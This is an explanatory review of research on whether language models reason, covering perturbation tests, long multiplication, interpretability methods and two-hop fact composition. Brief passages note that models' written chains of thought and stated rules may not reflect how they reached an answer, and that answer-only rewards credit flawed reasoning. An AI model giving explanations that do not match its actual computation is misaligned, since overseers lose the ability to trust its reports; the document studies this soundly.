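# Critiques of language-model reasoning and what they imply for interpreting and improving the models

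## What counts as reasoning, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. By 2022 the largest models could answer questions, write short programs and solve some school mathematics, and people began to call this reasoning. Since then researchers have published many tests that the models fail, often with problems that a patient adult can solve with pencil and paper. Other researchers have replied that the tests measured something other than reasoning, or that newer models pass them. The dispute has continued even as AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

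Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results, each of which depends on earlier ones. For example, if a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and sells 5 pencils, someone working out how many are left must find that the shop started with 12 before subtracting 5 to get 7.

Some would not accept so thin a definition. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) reviews the definitions in use and finds them vague; one survey counts both rule-bound logic and intuition as reasoning. Højer argues that language models do not reason, because a model maps a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for what comes next, and its training pushes it to match the statistics of its data, with nothing in the objective that enforces logic. This is a fair account of training by prediction. But any computer with a finite memory also maps one state to the next, including a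 computer that runs a flawless proof checker. Whether a model reasons therefore depends on which map it has learned, and researchers run tests to find that out.

Critics often merge three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model gets the pencil problem wrong, which an answer key is enough to show. The second is that a model reaches 7 by the wrong method, perhaps because the same problem was in its training data. Showing this requires evidence about how the model produced the answer. The third is that a network of this design can never do better. This is a mathematical claim, and failures by one year's models can't establish it, however many there are.

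### One pass, and many

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, some layers move information between positions in the text and others process each position on its own (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

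A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in one pass, however long the problem is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects the relevant proofs. Nearly all of them show that a transformer answering without intermediate text can solve only problems in TC0, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is probably outside that class.

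A model gets around the limit by writing a chain of thought, which is the text of intermediate steps before its answer, such as "3 times 4 is 12, and 12 minus 5 is 7". Every written token goes back into the input of the next pass, so the text serves as scratch paper. In 2022 researchers found that worked examples in the prompt, or just a request to think step by step, raised scores on simple logic and mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the length of the series is enough for the cups. With no bound on the steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program.

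These proofs concern what some setting of the network's weights could compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that they do not show that training will find such a setting. The claim that a model "can never" solve a problem therefore has mathematical support when the model is limited to a single pass and the problem is sufficiently serial. A critic of a model that writes out its steps needs some other argument, about what training can find or how much text the model may produce.

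Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known one, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in 2025. *ReSyn* (2026) summarizes the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training program picks a question and samples several answers from the model. An automatic checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the program then updates the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers can be checked automatically. In the method's plain form, the reward depends only on the final answer. If the correct answer is 7, a chain of thought that includes the error 3 × 4 = 13 but still arrives at 7 earns the same reward as a sound one.

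### Test designs

A perturbation test changes the surface of a problem but not its logic, for example by replacing pencils with marbles or giving a shop a name, and compares the model's scores on the two versions. Højer formalizes this for changes that don't affect the answer. A model is approximately invariant if its probability distributions over continuations of a problem *x* and of its altered form *t*(*x*) are within a small total variation distance ε of each other. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A drop in the score shows that surface features mattered, but not which ones, or whether the new wording was also harder to read. A steady score is evidence of invariance only to the changes tested.

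Many perturbation tests are meant to detect contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-4 answered 65% of physics questions correctly on a public, static set but only 26% on freshly generated ones. Memory can account for the whole gap only if the two sets were equally hard. Fresh questions only partly solve the problem, because a model can also learn the form of a question type. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, uses the term "approximate retrieval" for answers that a model assembles from similar questions in its training data. Outsiders can seldom check whether an answer was produced this way, because they do not know what was in that data.

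Other tests use puzzles of adjustable size, in which the rules stay the same while the number of steps grows. Apple researchers did this in 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) applies the idea to grammar, using sentences that nest one clause inside another. At the sixth level of complexity, Claude got 18.0% of the hard questions about plausible sentences right when it answered directly and 58.8% when it could think first. Such tests show the size at which a model breaks down, but they don't explain the breakdown well, because small errors compound. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes finishes a hundred-step puzzle only about 37% of the time, so its accuracy falls steeply as puzzles grow even though it uses the same method at every size.

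Another way to test reasoning is to use unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave GPT models and people puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, while the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports the reply that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of that period did badly without a programming tool. Making a task unfamiliar usually makes it harder in some other way too, so the experimenter has to find out which difference lowered the models' scores.

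Finally, researchers can read the model's explanation of its solution. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models coloured-grid puzzles called ConceptARC and asked for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers, solved 77.1% at medium effort, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73.0%. But the models sometimes produced the right grid from a rule the puzzle didn't intend. In one puzzle, the solver should keep the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed to find the rarest values, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that correct grids came with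 the intended rule about 70% of the time for the models and about 90% of the time for people.

However, the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, but this consistency is little evidence that the rule produced the grid.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what shows up on a given test. The same experiment also included a case where performance understated competence. When the puzzles came as images, o3's score at medium effort fell to 5.6%, yet a good share of the models' rules captured the intended idea. Among other errors, the models misjudged the size of the grid.

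Millière and Rathkopf argue that AI researchers use this distinction almost entirely to explain away success. They describe three obstacles that can hide a capacity. First, the test may demand something extra. For example, some models assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" but do badly when asked which sentence is better. Second, the model may get too little computation, as when it must answer at once without a chain of thought. Third, one mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) can learn a general method while answers they memorised earlier still disrupt their results.

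This defence could excuse any failure, so it is credible only when someone removes the proposed obstacle and the score recovers. Andrew Lampinen did this in a dispute over nested sentences. People had received instructions and practice, but the models had received neither. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method as fake because it is unlike a human's. A general algorithm for addition would amount to competence, however strange it was, but a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it could not be used to solve a new sum. By that standard, Claude's rule about rare values is flawed because it depends on arbitrary code numbers, so recolouring the grid could break it.

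Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, have tried to put the whole literature in order. They sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal, or tied to the physical world) and by the kind of failure:

- Fundamental failures are intrinsic to the architecture and turn up across many tasks. Their examples include the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot supply "B is A".
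- Application-specific limitations belong to one domain, such as working out what another person believes.
- Robustness failures are unstable successes, where reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes the answer.

The categories overlap, and Song and colleagues list cognitive biases as both fundamental and robustness failures. "Fundamental" also has two meanings, that a failure is widespread and that the model's design causes it. A survey of published failures can show that a failure is widespread, but showing that the design causes it requires comparing models with different designs. Such a comparison exists for the reversal curse, which does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learns to predict missing words from the words on both sides.

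Mitchell takes six principles of method from people who study babies and animals. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, doubt their hypotheses and run controls, vary the test items, be curious about mechanisms, distinguish performance from competence, and analyse errors and publish negative results. Her favourite example is Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems and convinced many scientists that he could calculate. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reading the questioner's expressions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) Mitchell describes a modern counterpart, an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and could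 still do so when the experimenters left the diagrams out.

### Recall, computation and the inside of the network

Good controls narrow down how a model might be getting its answers, but they can't always settle the question. A program that stores the answer to every pencil problem with numbers below 100 behaves the same on those problems as one that multiplies and subtracts. Only a problem outside the stored table can distinguish the two, and a tester who has not seen the training data does not know where the table ends. A real network may also do some of both. This is why researchers are interested in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network.

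Probing tests what information a model's internal values contain. A researcher runs the model on thousands of pencil problems, records the internal values (called activations) at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the number of pencils in the boxes from those values. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the layer carries information about that number, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe might even do the multiplication itself from traces of the two numbers being multiplied, so researchers prefer very simple probes.

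Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs a second problem with 5 boxes of 4 pencils, where the intermediate result is 20, and saves the activation that seems to hold it. The researcher then reruns the original problem with that activation copied in. If the answer changes from 7 to 15, later layers are subtracting 5 from whatever value is stored there, since a memorised 7 would not change to 15. If the answer stays at 7, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may keep the product in several places. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends such causal checks before anyone treats a chain of thought as an explanation.

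An attribution graph maps which internal features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, using 30 million features that more often stand for one recognisable concept. A graph for the pencil problem might show "3" and "4" feeding a feature for 12, which combines with "sells 5" to promote the answer 7. It might also show recall alongside this computation, as a second path straight from the wording to 7. The substitute copies the original imperfectly and reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining them, and the graphs gave the team satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original model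 to see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

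## Long multiplication and logic-grid puzzles

Long multiplication is a convenient test of multi-step reasoning because it requires only the times tables and addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses it alongside two other compositional tasks, which are solved by combining the solutions of smaller subtasks. In one, the model receives a list of whole numbers and must pick the set with the largest total without picking any two that are next to each other in the list. For example, the correct choice from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5. The other is the logic-grid puzzle, often called Einstein's puzzle, in which the model must use clues about a row of houses to work out who lives in each one and what they own.

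In one of the small puzzles, Peter, Eric and Arnold each live in one of three houses. Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis lover lives next to the soccer lover. If Eric lived in the middle house, the tennis and soccer lovers would not be neighbours, so Eric must live in the first house and Peter in the second. The solver then combines these positions with further clues to work out who drives which car.

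### The computation graph

Dziri and colleagues turned each problem into a computation graph, a diagram of the values that a standard method produces on the way to the answer. Arrows run to each value from the values needed to compute it. For 12 × 34, leaving out carries of zero, the graph looks like this (each product in layer 1 also has arrows from the two digits it multiplies):

```
Layer 0              1    2    3    4

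Layer 1    2×4=8     1×4=4     2×3=6     1×3=3
               \     /             \     /
Layer 2           48                  36
                     \              /
Layer 3               48 + 360 = 408
```

The longest path from the digits to the answer has three steps, so the graph's depth is 3. Its width stands for the number of values a solver must track at once, and layer 1 has four values. Dziri and colleagues also use average parallelism, the number of values divided by the depth, which here is 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7.

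Carries make the graph deeper. In 7 × 49, the solver has to split 7 × 9 = 63 into a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry, then add the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28. Longer numbers make the graph wider, because multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² one-digit products, which is 4 in the example above and 25 for a pair of five-digit numbers. These figures are for the school method. A model may multiply in another way, which would give its graph a different shape.

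### Scores as the problems grow

Dziri and colleagues ran their tests between January and May 2023. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. GPT-4 solved all the logic-grid puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, but only 10% of those with four of each and none with five of each. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's scores at most problem sizes, but the scores still fell to zero as the problems grew.

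To test whether the models had simply seen too little long multiplication, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, including three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit ones. The fine-tuned model solved nearly all new problems of the same sizes, but only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems, which are slightly larger.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples that spelled out every step, including carries. The model again scored almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. Small networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have learned their training examples, so the team kept training, at a cost of about $90,000, but saw no improvement.

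The failure with written steps matters more for the dispute, because the fixed number of layers in a forward pass cannot explain it.

### Matching fragments

Dziri and colleagues hypothesize that the models match fragments. They suggest that a model that has seen many problems containing 12 × 4 = 48 can reproduce that piece of the graph and combine it with other familiar pieces, without having learned a procedure that works for any numbers.

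To test this, they took each value in a model's written working, together with everything that led to it, and counted how often that piece of the graph occurred in the training data. Pieces from correctly solved problems occurred significantly more often than pieces from failed ones. This is a correlation, and common pieces may also be easy, for instance because they contain zeros. The researchers compared pieces of equal depth, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They say only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

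Dziri and colleagues also distinguished local errors, which are wrong calculations from correct inputs, from propagation errors, which are right calculations from inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, so the models could mostly do single steps but failed to combine them correctly. Of a fine-tuned model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from its fine-tuning, 82.3% came after at least one mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model remembered these products from its original training. It could also have computed the answers inside the network and made little use of the steps it wrote.

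Wrong answers often had correct digits at both ends. The team predicted this with relative information gain, the share of uncertainty about an output *Y* that disappears once an input *X* is known:

(*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*), where *H* measures uncertainty.

Knowing the last digit of one factor removes 22% of the uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and knowing the last digits of both removes all of it, so a model can get that digit right by learning a small table. The leading digit is also fairly easy to guess from the leading digits of the factors. But someone who multiplies properly gets these digits right too, so the middle digits are better evidence of whether a model has a method for multiplying.

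The final argument is mathematical and concerns how errors accumulate. Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and that after a mistake it returns to a correct value by luck with probability at most *c*. As chains get longer, accuracy then falls exponentially towards a level no higher than *c*/(*c* + ε). With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.1%, that is about 9%. The same argument applies to a person working with pencil and paper. It supports a forecast about language models only if we also assume that ε will not shrink much and that the models will not learn to check their work.

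Quanta Magazine presented the study, alongside theorems on transformers, as evidence of a hard limit on the models' abilities. But the theorems do not cover these three tasks. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all three, given the right weights.

### Taking the written steps away

A year later, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) got a small model to multiply long numbers without writing any steps. They first trained the model, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, twelve layers), to write out its working, which for 12 × 34 is 48 + 360. They reversed the digits of every number, so the model wrote "8 4 + 0 6 3" and then "8 0 4" for 408. This order puts the units first, so any carry the model needs comes from a column it has already written.

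Then they cut the working in the training examples from the left, leaving "4 + 0 6 3", then "+ 0 6 3" and so on, and kept training the model as the text shrank. In the main experiments they removed eight tokens in each round. By the end only the question and the answer remained, so the model had to do internally the steps it had previously written out. Their results for pairs of numbers of equal length were as follows.

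| Model and method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, prompted, no written steps | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted, written steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

Memorising whole products cannot explain the second row, because Deng and colleagues used only 808,000 training examples for each length, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. The model could still have relied on very small fragments, such as one-digit products, but it would also have needed a reliable way of combining them, and long multiplication consists of those two things.

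The experiment doesn't answer everything in *Faith and Fate*. Deng and colleagues trained a separate model for each number length and tested it at that length, whereas GPT-3 had failed on numbers longer than those it was trained on. The method was also unstable. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed to write out some of its steps, but it stayed above 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out all of them.

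Other researchers have tried different ways to make a model work through the steps internally instead of writing them out. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a model to predict the internal states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. The trained model multiplied four-digit numbers with 97% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step and reports that this makes training more stable.

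### Multiplication by later models

The 2023 scores are out of date. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B ten solved examples and had it answer without writing out any steps. It got 90.6% of four-digit products right.

Models multiply much better when they write out the steps, but this can take many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning did very poorly at multiplication, while reasoning models did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 products right in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check whose largest problem multiplies two nine-digit numbers. But that problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which has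 such a memorable pattern that the answer may well be in the training data.

Scores like these can also reflect the use of a calculator. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations. This works for anyone who just wants the right product, but it makes a correct answer from a chat service weak evidence about the network itself. They therefore tested small open models that had to answer immediately, without intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit products right. Over the whole test, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it could estimate a product's size well even when it could not get every digit.

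### Rules of thumb for short sums

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, to see how they answer short problems such as 226 − 68. Each number in these problems is a single token, and so is the answer, so the model has one forward pass to find it.

Researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. In Llama3-8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it solved. About 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough in each of the later layers.

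Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as the first number being even. The number 158 can get the highest score, even though no single rule picks it out, if one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results that end in 8, and several more favour other properties that 158 has. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

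To check that the model relies on these rules, the team switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the corresponding rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall further because each answer depends on several rules. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, it had plenty of relevant rules, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly too weak.

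This fits one half of the fragment hypothesis, since these models had no general procedure for arithmetic. It fits the other half less well, because a neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 does not store a piece of anyone's working. It applies to thousands of problems, including many that were not in the model's training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a comparable way, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their models read several digits as one token, while the school method depends on separating them. Models that read digit by digit might work differently.

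### How a network stores partial products

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two tiny transformers trained from scratch on the same 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. Each had two layers with four attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The one trained only on questions and answers got under 1% of products right. The other was trained with Deng and colleagues' method, which gradually removes the intermediate steps during training, and it got 100% right.

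What the successful network has to compute is easiest to see column by column. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. Column *k* of the answer needs every product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from the column before. Bai and colleagues call this total *ĉ*ₖ. Its last digit goes into the answer, and whatever is left after dividing by ten and rounding down is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

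| Column | Products | Carry in | Total *ĉ*ₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×4 + 2×3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The middle columns are the hardest when multiplying two four-digit numbers. Column 3 has four products to add, and carries make it depend on every column to its right.

The successful network splits this work between its layers. As it processes the question, heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits, one from each factor, and store each pair at the current position. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs for that column. For column 2, it needs *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂. It retrieves the first from the position of *b*₀, the other two from the position of *b*₂, and the information for the carry from other positions,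 including that of the first answer digit. The network thus uses positions in the question for storage, although it writes no working.

A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit, rather than the digits' product. This average is enough for later parts of the network to tell which pair it was. In the final layer, the vectors for the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. A network with this arrangement could easily get a digit wrong and still get its parity right. Bolton and colleagues found such errors in Qwen3.5-2B. When the model's tens digit was wrong, its parity was still right 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. However, models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern, and nobody has yet traced Qwen's errors to a prism inside it.

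Bai and colleagues tested whether each network had the totals *ĉ*ₖ by training a linear probe to read them from the second layer. The probe was far more accurate on the successful network. The other network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one early in training, then column 2, and never the four columns in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. *Faith and Fate* described this pattern of easy ends and a hard middle in 2023, and Bai and colleagues' results show how it arises. The easy digits soon stop contributing error, and the small weight adjustments made during training do not produce the long-range connections that the middle digits require.

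Based on this diagnosis, the team added a second goal to the failed network's training. The network still had to predict the answer, but a simple linear readout from its second-layer heads also had to predict the running total *ĉ*ₖ for each column. Training minimised the ordinary error plus a weighted error on these totals. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy with no written steps at any stage, and it had formed a similar pattern of storage and retrieval. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the remedy is specific to multiplication, because someone must already know the method to supply the totals.

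### A limit of the architecture or of the training

The failing and successful networks had the same layers and heads, so the architecture could store and retrieve partial products, but training on answers alone did not find the weights that do this. This is evidence against the explanation in *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, the University of Chicago's public account of this research, which attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information.

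Training on answers alone can also work to some extent. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small this way on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used, and it reached 29% accuracy on four-digit problems. They also cite a two-billion-parameter model, MathGLM-2B, that reached 95%. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes other work that raised accuracy on five-digit problems from 0% to 99.9% with techniques such as reversing the digits and training on short numbers before long ones. So for numbers of a fixed, moderate length, the limit that *Faith and Fate* found comes from the training method.

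Multiplying numbers longer than any in training is harder, and Wei argues that a model's design matters here. Wei lays out all the products of single binary digits on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the local rule from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without a mistake by applying the rule thousands of times. Small transformers also learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

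So a network's design affects how far a learned rule generalizes, but Wei's comparison favours the winning network. The grid supplies the partial products, and its layout suits a network that looks only at neighbouring cells. The transformers had a few thousand parameters and wrote no text, so their failure is weak evidence about a large model that writes out its working. GPT-3's failure in 2023 is more relevant to that case, but it came from one model and one style of written working. Later models' success with nine-digit numbers is also inconclusive, because outsiders don't know how long the multiplications in their training data were.

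## Questions that require joining two facts

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person first recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, which the question never mentions, the bridge entity. Answering a two-hop question requires only two facts, whereas long multiplication requires a procedure that a model may never have learned. An experimenter can check beforehand that the model has both facts.

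When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that can write a chain of thought can first write "Dallas is in Texas" and then answer a simple question about Texas. If the model must answer immediately, it can only join the two facts inside the network, by finding Texas and then using it to look up the capital, which researchers call latent reasoning. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model did this, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents and the model could have learned to associate them directly.

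### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. The models consistently failed on some questions even though they could supply each fact separately, a failure Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples for which a model gets *x* → *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) → *g*(*f*(*x*)) right but *x* → *g*(*f*(*x*)) wrong. In the Dallas question, *f* takes a city to its state and *g* takes a state to its capital. The paper confirms the gap in newer models, including Llama 3, and extends the test beyond trivia to tasks such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

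The definition rules out missing knowledge as the cause, but the failure could have several other causes. For example, the network may have too few layers for two lookups, or it may store facts in a form that a second lookup can't use.

### Facts that work in one direction

Even a single fact can be available in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with facts about invented celebrities, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. One set of training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. After fine-tuning on the sentences that began with the description, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from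 the name only 0.1% of the time. For sentences that began with the name, the figures were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. When tested in reverse, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so they hadn't learned even a weak version of the reversed fact.

Questions about real people show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This second test is harder to interpret, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often parent and child appear in each order in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information.

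Models easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the reversal curse is a problem with how training stores the fact rather than a failure of logic. How the fact is stored depends on the kind of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) use every training text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names left intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinarily trained models given the same amount of computation.

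### Facts learned apart

A model that correctly answers a two-hop question about the real world may have joined two facts or simply remembered the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out the second possibility by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 trios of names, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. The test used the other 243.

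The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on questions that joined two of them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Llama 3 8B could answer some questions without writing out its reasoning when both facts about a trio were in the same training document or in the prompt. The team suggests that a shared document lets the model link Russ to Showing directly, which would make the result weaker evidence of two lookups. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another version in which they taught the model only an invented first fact, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and asked for a fact about Scala from its original training. It answered about 20% of these questions without writing out its reasoning. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so it combined roughly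 a third of the pairs it could have combined.

Balesni and colleagues first posted the work in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and claimed in the subtitle that models fail to make the connection. In the revised version, they conclude that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and warn that an artificial set-up can hide an ability, just as memorised answers can make a model seem to have one it lacks. They don't know why one natural fact makes such a difference. They guess that the original failure occurred because training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce Hay as an output, in a form that doesn't work as the input to a second lookup. Writing "Hay" solves this because the name then enters the network as ordinary text.

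### How many hops current models manage

Scores on natural facts have risen a good deal since then. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from facts that seldom occur together. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). A three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

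GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Two models from 2025 did better, especially when the prompt ended with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler contains no information about the problem. It gives the network more positions for parallel computation, but no additional layers. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and discarded answers that came with visible reasoning. He puts the probability that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the Gemini scores at a little under 10%.

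Retrieval from memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the needed facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Models were also better at adding up several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of lookups. The network can recall the parts of a sum in parallel, but each lookup in a chain depends on the result of the previous one.

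Smaller models can fail to join two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on seven short sentences: three giving people's birth years, three saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question about when someone in the second group was born. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, and none reliably beat guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50% accuracy, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

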